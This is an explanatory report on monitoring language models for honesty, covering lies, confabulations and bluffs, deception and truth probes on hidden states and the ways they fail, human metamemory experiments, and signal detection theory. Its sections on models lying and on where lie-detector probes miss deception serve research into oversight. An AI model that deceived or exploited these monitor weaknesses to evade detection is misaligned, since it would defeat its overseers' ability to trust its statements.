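# How Language Models Represent Not Knowing, and What This Means for Monitoring Their Honesty

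## Lies, confabulations, errors and bluffs: what an honesty monitor has to tell apart

An honesty monitor assesses whether a language model believes its own statements. Some monitors are second language models that read the text. Others read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, because a lie can look exactly like an honest reply in the text. Developers would like such a check for models that write code unattended or answer questions about their own goals. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) separates a weak hope, that a detector adds something to a wider audit, from a strong hope, that it could support, with 95% confidence, a claim about what a model believes. Based on its own tests, the paper concludes that the strong hope is "well out of reach for current methods".

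The word "believes" is difficult to apply to a language model. Its training text settles the answers to many questions but leaves many others open, and the model often answers those anyway, partly because training tends to reward guessing over giving no answer. There may be no clear answer to whether the model believes these guesses, but the monitor still has to score them.

### One false sentence, several causes

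Suppose a user asks a model where a minor composer was born. The right answer is Graz, but the model replies, "Her birthplace is Vienna."

Suppose a model is asked where a composer born in Graz comes from, and it answers Vienna. The answer is a lie if the model has Graz stored but says Vienna because its instructions tell it to hide her birthplace. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. The answer is a confident error if the training text linked her name to Vienna so often, perhaps because she worked there for decades, that the model handles Vienna much as it handles a known fact. It is a confabulation if training left no birthplace stored and the model produces Vienna because many composers come from there, with nothing in its internal state that counts against the answer. It is a bluff if the internal state does register that the birthplace is missing,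 but the model still says Vienna without hedging. A model can also mislead by saying "I don't know" when it has Graz stored, though the same reply is sincere when it has no birthplace stored.

| Case | What the model's internal state supports | What the model says |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Graz | "Graz" |
| Lie | Graz | "Vienna" |
| Confident error | Vienna | "Vienna" |
| Confabulation | No place in particular | "Vienna" |
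| Bluff | No place in particular, plus a signal that the answer is missing | "Vienna" |
| Sincere ignorance | No place in particular | "I don't know" |
| Feigned ignorance | Graz | "I don't know" |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define "supports" precisely. A statement φ is true for a model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ, where K is the knowledge the model acquired in training. It is false if P(not-φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ, and neither if both probabilities fall short. If φ is "her birthplace is Vienna", then P(φ | K) reaches its threshold in the confident error, P(not-φ | K) reaches its threshold in the lie, and neither does in the confabulation or the bluff. This definition doesn't distinguish a confabulation from a bluff, which requires the model to have a further signal that knowledge is missing. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues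 (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, cite four earlier works for the claim that internal states record whether a model knows an answer, so bluffs are at least plausible.

Researchers have often failed to separate these cases. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier honesty benchmarks for often treating a lack of knowledge as active deception. The formulas in Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues' *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) could easily lead to the same mistake. They set the probability of hallucination at 1 − P(truth) and the probability of lying at 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where "lying intent" means that the prompt tells or tempts the model to mislead. If a model is told to lie about a birthplace it never learned, nearly every reply will raise the measured probability of lying. Huan and colleagues reserve the word "lying" for questions whose answer the model knows. Without that restriction,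 the formula would count confabulations as lies.

### From hidden states to a flag

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and these vectors are the hidden states. Huan and colleagues give the standard rule for computing them:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

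The hidden state of token i at layer l is its state at the previous layer plus two terms, a and m. The attention module produces a, which brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward module, which works on each token's vector separately, produces m. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The earlier vectors can hold information that never appears in the output, so monitors read them.

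A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off these vectors. To train one, a researcher collects statements with labels, such as true and false, runs each through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over the whole reply. A linear probe then computes

score = h · θ + β

where θ is a direction in the space of hidden states and β a constant. Logistic regression can find θ. A simpler method, which Al Zami and colleagues use, subtracts the average hidden state of one group of examples from the average of the other. Either way, scoring a new reply takes one dot product and no second run of the model. Probes can also be much larger: Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train small transformers that read six layers and many tokens at once.

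Turning scores into flags requires a threshold, usually set so that only a small share of honest answers exceeds it. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, sets it so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions would be flagged. The share of honest statements above the threshold is the false alarm rate, and the share of lies above it is the hit rate. Moving the threshold can change the hit rate considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe had a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues re-ran the probe, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the hit rate to 73.2%.

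Even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when lies are rare. If 1,000 of a model's 1,000,000 answers are lies, a monitor with those corrected rates raises 732 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones.

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so it measures the detector without fixing a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means that the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round. A detector with a good AUROC can still fail as an alarm. On one Liars' Bench dataset, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. This can happen when the threshold was set on ordinary text and conversations of a new kind all score below it.

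### Truth, correctness and deception are different targets

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of training examples, so the labels determine what it detects. Three kinds of label are common, and people easily confuse the resulting probes.

Truth probes are trained on statements, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", labeled true or false. Correctness probes are trained on questions labeled by whether the model then answers them correctly, and can be used before the model answers. Deception probes are usually trained on replies the model gives when told to be honest and when told to deceive, or on role-play in which a character has a reason to mislead someone.

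Ideal versions of the three probes would give different readings in the composer cases. For the lie, the truth probe should indicate "false", the correctness probe that the model can answer, and the deception probe that the model is being deceptive. For the confident error, all three should indicate that nothing is wrong, because Vienna is the right answer according to what the model has learned. For the confabulation, the correctness probe should indicate a likely mistake and the deception probe should indicate no deceit. The truth probe has no correct reading for the confabulation because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a two-class probe must classify every statement as true or false, even one that is neither for the model. Their datasets include invented cases such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" to expose this problem. A score near 0.5 doesn't solve it, because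 that score may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak.

The labels cause a related problem. Researchers usually label statements by checking the facts, for example on a map, but the city in question may not have appeared in the model's training data. A statement can then be labelled "false" even though the model has no information that contradicts it, and the probe learns to group some cases of ignorance with known falsehoods.

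Truth probes used as lie detectors also often miss deception that contains no falsehood. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three small models with questions such as what a hippopotamus eats. One misleading reply was the defensible remark that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Probes trained on isolated true and false statements flagged 79–84% of the lies but only 47–57% of the misleading replies, and they wrongly flagged 18–28% of the honest ones. Training on short dialogues narrowed the gap between lies and misleading replies for all three models.

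Deception probes have the opposite weakness: they may respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the statement itself. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions when the replies contained nothing that could be a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that probes can also respond to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on such pairs, which means these probes mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. Their own probe, which was designed with this test in mind and whose training data included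 instructions to answer falsely, scored 1.0.

### What the definition of lying requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for lying under the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In a story by Sartre, for example, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by making up a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there. A confident error is not a lie, because the speaker believes it.

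Work on language models mostly keeps the belief condition and drops the intention. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it false, though they acknowledge that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues set deceptive intent aside and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not they are. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want detectors for a narrower target, strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They distinguish this from being wrong, hallucinating, and saying known falsehoods without that aim.

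All of these definitions require the model to have a belief about the answer. Test sets commonly establish this by checking that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, which also removes the questions on which it has no belief. A confabulation is not a lie under these definitions, because the model has no belief about the answer. For the same reason, it is not honest in the sense of reporting what one believes.

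Some philosophers would loosen the condition that a liar must believe the statement is false. Carson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that it is enough for the speaker to believe it is probably false, or simply not to believe it is true. Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying. These definitions would count some guesses as lies, which is perhaps harsher than their supporters would want for a machine. If a model's best guess is Vienna at 15%, with the other 85% spread over hundreds of towns, Vienna is the most likely answer but also probably false. Carson's definition would make an unqualified answer of "Vienna" a lie, if a probability inside a model counts as a belief. So would the three-way scheme of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad with ξ at 0.8, since "not Vienna" has 85% support. The problem hardly arises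 for yes-or-no questions, where the better guess has at least even odds, but for open questions, whether a guess counts as a lie depends partly on the chosen probability threshold.

### Whether a bluff is dishonest

A model that bluffs about someone's birthplace misrepresents how good its grounds are for the answer. This is similar to bluffing in poker, where a player misrepresents the strength of a hand without having to name any cards.

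The case for calling this dishonest rests on Fried's view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that to assert something is to give an implicit warranty that it is true and to invite belief on the strength of that assurance. A model that answers "Vienna" without qualification, while it internally represents not knowing the answer, gives that warranty without grounds. Fried still requires a liar to believe the statement false, so on his account the bluff is a bad warranty but not a lie. Simpson's broader definition requires only that the speaker lack belief in what she says.

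One can reply that the model has asserted nothing it believes to be false, since its sentence is about a composer and makes no claim about confidence. Frankfurt (1988) leaves room for this reply in *On Bullshit* when he observes that a man who lies about the money in his pocket also misleads people about his own mind, yet makes no statement about it. Frankfurt holds that nobody can lie without thinking he knows the truth. He places bluffing closer to bullshit, his term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and he considers bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. He also thinks it unavoidable "whenever circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking about", which is roughly the position of a model that has to answer every question. But his bullshitter hides his intentions, and a model may not have any. Smith and colleagues would ask whether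 the model's flat tone occurs because of its effect on the reader, as a poker player's bet does, or is a habit left over from training.

A bluff seems to be dishonest about what the speaker knows without being a lie. Calling it dishonest requires an internal signal that the model doesn't know the answer, because a confabulation without that signal doesn't misrepresent anything the model registers. Whether bluffs are classed as dishonest also determines whether a flag on one counts as a hit or a false alarm, and a single error rate that mixes bluffs with confabulations will hide the difference.

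Experiments can test whether monitors flag sincere guesses as lies and whether they miss dishonesty about what the model knows. The first test compares the false alarm rate on confabulated answers with the rate on answers the model knows to be true. The second covers cases such as a model that knows the answer is Graz but replies "I don't know". It needs feigned and sincere denials in identical words, and an AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the monitor cannot tell them apart.

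## Memory experiments: how people and animals know that they do not know

Bluffing differs from confabulating in that the speaker notices that an answer is missing. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people notice gaps in their knowledge as part of research on metamemory, meaning all judgments about the contents of one's own memory. Much of this research starts from a familiar experience, in which someone can't recall a composer's birthplace but feels sure of knowing it, and would pick it out of a list.

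### Recall, judge, recognise

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) measured the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that an answer is in memory even though one cannot recall it. Participants tried to recall answers. Whenever they failed, they judged whether the answer was in their memory, then took a recognition test on the same item. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, these judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), who describe Hart's study as the first empirical research on the subject, found that the feeling also predicts relearning.

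Researchers often score the accuracy of these judgments with gamma. They take every pair made up of one item the person later recognised and one the person didn't, leave out ties, and compute

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C counts the pairs in which the recognised item had the stronger feeling of knowing and D counts the pairs in which it had the weaker one. A gamma of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + γ)/2, so gamma measures much the same thing as AUROC.

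People's feeling of knowing an answer they cannot recall is typically modestly accurate. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) report a mean gamma of 0.28, which means that the feeling put 64% of pairs of questions in the right order. Ranking the questions by how often other people recall the answer predicted a person's performance better, with a gamma of 0.38.

People do have some private information about their memories. In two experiments that Nelson and Narens describe, one person tried to recall answers until they had missed 15, then ranked those 15 by how likely they were to recognise each. An observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who had not also ranked them. The person predicted recognition significantly better than the judge. The observer's accuracy fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either, so some of the private information may be visible to anyone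 who sees the hesitations and near misses.

Nelson and Narens also supplied the terms that most later work uses. They divide thinking into an object level, where processes such as memory search run, and a meta-level, which holds a model of those processes. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops a process. In their account of recall, a person decides whether to begin a search based on a quick feeling of knowing, and keeps searching while that feeling stays above a threshold. If the search produces a candidate answer, the person says it aloud only if their confidence in it passes another threshold.

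Some evidence suggests that these thresholds can move while memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana increased the number of wrong answers people gave without changing how many right ones they recalled. In signal detection theory, such a threshold is called the criterion. The division between monitoring and control also helps describe two of the cases that an honesty monitor has to handle. In a confabulation, the model's own monitoring fails, while in a bluff it works but control doesn't hold the answer back.

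### What the feeling of knowing reads

Hart thought that a monitor in memory directly detects whether an item is stored. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this direct-access account to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. If the account is right, the feeling of knowing should reflect whether the item is stored, even when the search for it goes wrong.

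Two rival accounts explain the feeling of knowing without assuming a directory of what is in memory. In the cue-familiarity account, people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the terms of the question are. In Koriat's accessibility account, they judge by how much comes to mind during the search and how easily, but can't directly tell whether it is correct. Both accounts treat the feeling as an inference, and both predict particular illusions of knowledge.

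Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, looked for a false feeling of knowing in arithmetic. Participants practised unfamiliar problems such as 23 × 27, some of them many times. Before each answer, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving it from memory and computing it, too little time to retrieve the answer first. Successful retrieval earned a much larger reward. Participants' choices were mostly accurate, but correlated more closely with how often they had seen the parts of a problem than with whether they knew its answer. When the experimenters changed a practised multiplication into an addition with the same numbers, participants chose retrieval just as often as for the original problem, although they had never learned the new answer.

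Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested whether people might have been glimpsing the old answer to the old problem. They showed 25 participants some problems repeatedly but let them answer on only two of every seven showings. On the other five, the screen cleared after participants made their choice. This made the problem familiar while their memory of the answer stayed weak. People's choices followed the familiarity of the problem, and in a second experiment they did so even when the exposure had taken place a day earlier.

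*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) found the same separation with word pairs. Showing people the cue words beforehand raised their feeling of knowing without improving recall, and having them generate the target words improved recall without raising the feeling. The separation was less clear in the third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, because both kinds of preparation raised the feeling.

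Koriat's main evidence comes from tests of memory for letter strings. In his first experiment, 30 students saw 40 strings of four consonants, each for one second. After each string, they spent 18 seconds largely on naming colours, then reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but scored nothing on a trial if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason not to guess. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

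| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

People's feeling of knowing grew stronger as they recalled more letters, including wrong ones. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but worse recognition in 15 of 19. If the feeling came from direct access to the stored string, wrong letters should not have strengthened it.

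Koriat's account can also explain why the feeling of knowing is usually right. Of the letters the students reported, 88.8% were correct, so the number that came to mind was a good guide to how many they had stored. The feeling should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong, and Koriat had found this in an earlier study. Participants matched English antonyms to antonyms in unrelated languages, and for pairs that most people got wrong, their feeling of knowing was higher when they were wrong than when they were right. In the letter experiment, two students each reported the four letters from the previous trial, all of them wrong, with a mean rating of 90.

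Those two trials look like small examples of confident errors. The students answered from information they had stored, but it was about a different question.

The evidence against direct access is not conclusive. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which flashing the correct answer very briefly raised recall from 10% to 28% but hardly changed the feeling of knowing. They conclude that the feeling reflects only well-established long-term memories, which is compatible with direct access. It is harder to reconcile direct access with their finding that people had a stronger feeling of knowing for word pairs they had recalled once but believed they had recalled five times than for pairs they had recalled five times but believed they had recalled once. The familiarity and accessibility accounts are also easier to combine with each other than with a directory. The terms of a question are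 available at once, and fragments of an answer accumulate during the search, so a judgment made after 850 milliseconds may well rest on different material from one made after half a minute.

Koriat also makes a criticism of method that applies well beyond memory research. Suppose an experimenter asks for the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the participant says "Andorra", the experimenter usually moves on. If the participant says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter treats it as a failure to recall and asks for a feeling of knowing, which also reveals that the answer was wrong. The experimenter classifies the replies by what the experimenter knows, but for the participant both are answers, and the real contrast is with having nothing to say. Researchers who label a model's statements by checking a map are also classifying them by their own knowledge rather than the model's.

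### Deciding that one does not know

A weak feeling of knowing can just mean that little has come to mind yet. But people also judge firmly, and very quickly, that they do not know something. Kolers and Palef (1976) were among the first to document this, which they called "knowing not". Nelson and Narens found the result paradoxical because people answered "no" before they could have finished searching their memory, whereas being certain that a book is missing from a library normally requires checking the shelves.

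Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed in 1981 that a question first triggers a quick, rough search of memory for anything relevant. If the search finds nothing, the person says "don't know" at once. If it finds something, the person checks whether it answers the question and, if it doesn't, says "don't know" more slowly and with less confidence. Most people could say immediately that they don't know a stranger's blood type, but might hesitate over a brother's.

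Their experiments directly tested whether people store the fact that they don't know something. Participants memorised sentences giving simple facts about people, including some that stated explicitly that a particular thing was unknown. Participants were slower to reply "don't know" to questions about those things than to questions about which they had learned nothing, presumably because the stored sentence was relevant material that they had to examine. If people recognised their ignorance by finding a stored label for it, the explicit sentences should have produced the fastest "don't know" replies. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories in six experiments.

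People thus seem to infer that they don't know something mostly from what a memory search turns up, although they can also store the fact that they don't know it, for instance after failing at the same quiz question twice. The inference also depends on what they expect to remember. Someone who finds no memory of ever breaking a leg concludes that it never happened, because they would expect to remember it. Someone who finds no memory of eating an apple on a particular Tuesday concludes only that they don't know whether they did, because they could easily have forgotten it.

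People who sincerely say "don't know" may still remember something about the answer. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, asked 56 participants for missing words and for features of those words. "TOT" stands for tip of the tongue. Participants could identify some features correctly even when they had said they did not know the word. A test for feigned ignorance would therefore be wrong to treat every trace of knowledge as evidence of concealment.

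If these accounts are right, people are most likely to feel wrongly that they know an answer when the question's terms are familiar but they never learned the fact. Someone asked for the birthplace of a famous composer may not have learned it, but will think of cities, teachers and concert halls, which make an answer feel close. If they had never heard of the composer, they should answer "don't know" quickly and reliably.

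### Children and monkeys

*Metacognition of Ignorance* (Perner, 2011) describes young children who guess what is in a closed box and, until they are about four to six years old, can't say afterwards whether they knew or were guessing. They may not understand the words "know" and "guess", or they may not notice the difference between the two. Experiments with animals avoid the need for words by having the animal act on its memory.

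Hampton published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2001. Two rhesus monkeys each saw an image and then waited. Before the test appeared, they could usually choose to take it or decline it, but on about a third of the trials they had to take it. The test was to find the image among four. Success earned a peanut, and declining earned a less attractive food pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, as one would expect if they declined when their memory was poor. When Hampton left out the image at the start of a trial, so that there was nothing to remember, the monkeys declined more often.

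The monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the four images, so they could not have been reacting to how difficult it looked. They must have used something available when they chose, most plausibly the strength of the memory. This makes the behaviour metamemory in a functional sense. A monkey need not represent itself as having memories to do this, since an animal could learn to decline the test whenever some internal quantity is low, much as it learns to eat when hungry.

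In 2018, Miyamoto and colleagues tested whether a specific brain area supports judgments about things never experienced. Their monkeys studied lists of pictures, judged whether a test picture was old or new, and then bet high or low on their answer. Brain imaging linked the quality of bets about new pictures to the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. When the researchers temporarily silenced this area with a drug, the monkeys' bets about new pictures became less accurate, but their bets about old pictures remained good and they could still tell old pictures from new ones.

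This result is strong because the intervention separates judging one's ignorance from having a weak memory. If one mechanism produced confidence about both old and new pictures from a single scale of familiarity, silencing the area should have impaired both kinds of bet. However, the result concerns a special kind of ignorance. A monkey that correctly calls a picture new knows that it has not seen the picture, whereas a person who never learned someone's birthplace has no correct answer to be confident about.

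### Patients who answer falsely without deceit

Some patients with brain damage give false accounts of their lives and show no sign of knowing the accounts are false. Moscovitch, who in 1989 called this "honest lying", described a man who had been married for more than thirty years but said he had been married for about four months. The man also said, correctly, that he had four children, and he noticed the contradiction, joking that this was good going for four months. When asked how it was possible, he gave another false explanation, that he and his wife had adopted them.

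Loss of memory alone doesn't explain such answers, since many people with severe amnesia say that they can't remember. In 1986 Shimamura and Squire used a version of Hart's procedure to compare different amnesic patients. Some had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe vitamin B1 deficiency, usually in heavy drinkers. These patients predicted poorly which answers they would recognise. Other amnesic patients, including people who had recently received electroconvulsive therapy, predicted about as well as healthy participants. In 1989 Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire reported that patients with frontal-lobe damage had an inaccurate feeling of knowing for recently learned material, although they were not amnesic.

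Memory and the monitoring of memory can therefore fail separately. The evidence that poor monitoring leads to confabulation is weaker. Confabulation is most noticeable early in Korsakoff's syndrome and often fades, but researchers found the deficit in the feeling of knowing in chronic patients, whom they had not selected for confabulating. A poor feeling of knowing may make false answers more likely but not be enough to cause them.

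Clinical confabulation also covers more than this report's use of the word. Some patients act on what they say, for example by trying to leave the hospital for a job they retired from years ago. They seem to believe their statements, which often draw on a real but misplaced memory, so these cases are closer to confident errors. As with confabulation in the narrower sense, these patients have no hidden belief that their statements are false, so a lie detector would have nothing to detect.

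### What carries over to language models

The experimental designs carry over best to language models. If an internal signal predicts a model's mistakes, a researcher can test whether it tracks the missing answer or the familiarity of the question. Reder and Ritter separated the two in people, and a researcher can do the same with a model by using familiar names to ask about a fact it never learned. The comparison between the person, the observer and the judge is just as useful. If a second model that sees only the question predicts the first model's errors as well as the signal does, the signal may contain little information beyond the difficulty of the question.

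Language models can also monitor what they know without consistently using this to control their reasoning. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models' ratings before answering tracked their later correctness, but the length of their reasoning did not consistently follow the ratings. Cao and colleagues call these ratings a feeling of knowing, but they collected them for all questions, whereas Hart asked only about answers people had failed to recall. Oh and Gobet (2025) translated Nelson and Narens's theory into algorithms for language models in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, but have not tested them.

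The mechanisms are a weaker basis for comparison. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, offer the most concrete link between the two kinds of memory. In their scheme each memory has a key, which serves as its address, and a value, which holds its content. A query q retrieves a weighted mixture of the values,

v̂ = Σₙ αₙ vₙ

where αₙ depends on how well q matches key n. Cue familiarity would fit naturally here as the strength of the match, which can be high whatever the value contains.

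The attention modules of a language model score each match as q · kₙ / √D, where D is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and so do scores of 5.1, 5 and 5. Attention therefore always retrieves something, and the result can be the same whether the query matched all the keys well or none of them. Gershman and colleagues note that ordinary linear layers are also equivalent to key-value memories, but their weights need not add up to 1. In these layers, a poor match can produce a weak output, which later layers could in principle use as a sign that nothing was found. Experiments on the internal activity of trained models would have to test whether they do this.

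Human response times have no simple counterpart in language models. A person who finds nothing relevant can stop searching early, whereas a standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether or not it has the answer. Fast and slow "don't know" responses might correspond to earlier and later layers, or to shorter and longer written reasoning, but the human data support neither mapping. The frontopolar result makes it reasonable to look for a separate component for ignorance in a model, but doesn't show that one exists.

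The patients gave fluent false answers, and explained them when challenged, without any intent to deceive. A language model that invents a reason for its mistake may also have no intent to deceive, or it may have detected that it lacked the answer and responded anyway.

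## Signal detection theory: what happens to a monitor at the edge of knowledge

Honesty monitors score each statement, and the scores of lies, guesses and sincere answers overlap. Signal detection theory describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from such scores. It dates from the 1950s and has since been applied to vision, memory, baggage screening and mammograms. The theory separates errors that occur because an observer can't tell two states apart from errors that occur because the observer says "yes" too readily or too rarely. A developer can quickly correct the second kind by moving the monitor's threshold, but this doesn't reduce the overlap between scores.

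### Two curves and a criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* begins with someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps. The listener's brain combines sounds, smells and outlines into one number, x, which measures the evidence that another person is there. On average, x is higher when another person is there, but it varies with the fog and with noise in the nervous system, so it is sometimes high even when no one else is there.

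The standard model assumes that x follows a bell curve in both cases, with mean μₛ when the signal is present, mean μₙ when it is absent, and the same standard deviation σ. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

d′ = (μₛ − μₙ) / σ

The observer says "yes" whenever x exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. The hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are the shares of signals and non-signals that get a "yes", and lowering the criterion raises both. An experimenter who knows only H and F can work back to the observer's sensitivity and criterion:

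d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, and c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves. In Landy's example, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and wrongly says "yes" on 21 of 60 trials without a signal. This gives a d′ of 1.17 and a c of −0.20, a slight leaning towards "yes".

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to language models that refuse requests. Unsafe requests are the signals and a refusal is a "yes". System prompts changed how readily the models refused more than how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The refusal rate alone would not have separated these two effects.

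The best place for the criterion depends on how common signals are and on what mistakes cost. Landy derives it, measured in standard deviations from the no-signal mean, as

c_opt = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, with β = [P(N)/P(S)] × [V(N)/V(S)]

where P(S) and P(N) are the shares of signals and non-signals, and V(S) and V(N) are the gains from being right rather than wrong about each. Rare signals push the criterion up and costly misses push it down. Baggage screeners face both pressures, since bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous. When signals are unusually rare or common, or one mistake costs more than the other, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

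Plotting H against F as the criterion moves from one end to the other traces the ROC curve, and the area under this curve is the AUROC. With equal variances, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, so a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 4 gives 0.998.

The two curves often differ in width. Plotting z(H) against z(F) turns the ROC into a straight line whose slope is the no-signal standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) puts the slope for human recognition memory at about 0.80, so the standard deviation of the evidence is about 1.25 times as large for items people have seen before as for new ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) found slopes both above and below 1 in the confidence of four language models. When the slope isn't 1, the d′ calculated from H and F changes with the threshold, so a result at a lenient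 threshold is a poor guide to performance at a strict one.

Landy also describes a rival model in which the observer is in either a "detect" state or a "no-detect" state, with no graded evidence. Its ROC is two straight lines instead of a smooth curve, so the shape of the ROC can help show whether knowledge gives way to ignorance gradually or abruptly.

### Confidence in one's own answers

In the experiments on the feeling of knowing, people judged the contents of their own memory. Signal detection theory treats this kind of judgment as a second task. The observer first decides which of two stimuli appeared (the type-1 task), then rates their confidence in that decision (the type-2 task). High confidence is a type-2 hit if the decision was right and a type-2 false alarm if it was wrong.

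In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) advise against gamma, the usual measure in memory research, because it is affected by a general tendency to give high or low ratings. They also advise against putting the type-2 rates into the formula for d′. An example in Maniscalco and Lau's (2014) *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* shows that the result depends on the observer's threshold for reporting high confidence, even when the observer's information stays the same. The observer has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. If the observer reports high confidence when x is more than one standard deviation from that criterion, high confidence accompanies 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones, which gives a "type-2 d′" of 1.30. The figure falls to 1.12 if the threshold is half a standard deviation and rises to 1.50 if it is two.

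Galvin and colleagues (2003) explained that this happens because the criterion cuts through both bell curves, so the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers no longer follow the bell curves that the formula for d′ assumes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) still uses type-2 d′ as its main measure for language models, but backs it up with the type-2 AUROC, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curves.

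The type-2 AUROC has a different weakness. It rises when the type-1 task gets easier. Someone who guesses blindly between two options is right half the time by luck, and self-knowledge can't tell them which guesses were right. To correct for this, *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced meta-d′. For any d′ and criterion, signal detection theory determines the type-2 ROC of an ideal observer, who uses all the type-1 evidence when rating confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ whose ideal curve passes through the real observer's type-2 rates.

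Suppose the observer with a d′ of 2 reported high confidence in 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 could produce those rates, so meta-d′ is 1 and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that the observer's confidence ratings reflect all the information used in the decision.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that the ratio still depends somewhat on type-1 performance and has quite poor test-retest reliability at standard numbers of trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepts such criticisms but finds no measure that clearly outperforms the ratio.

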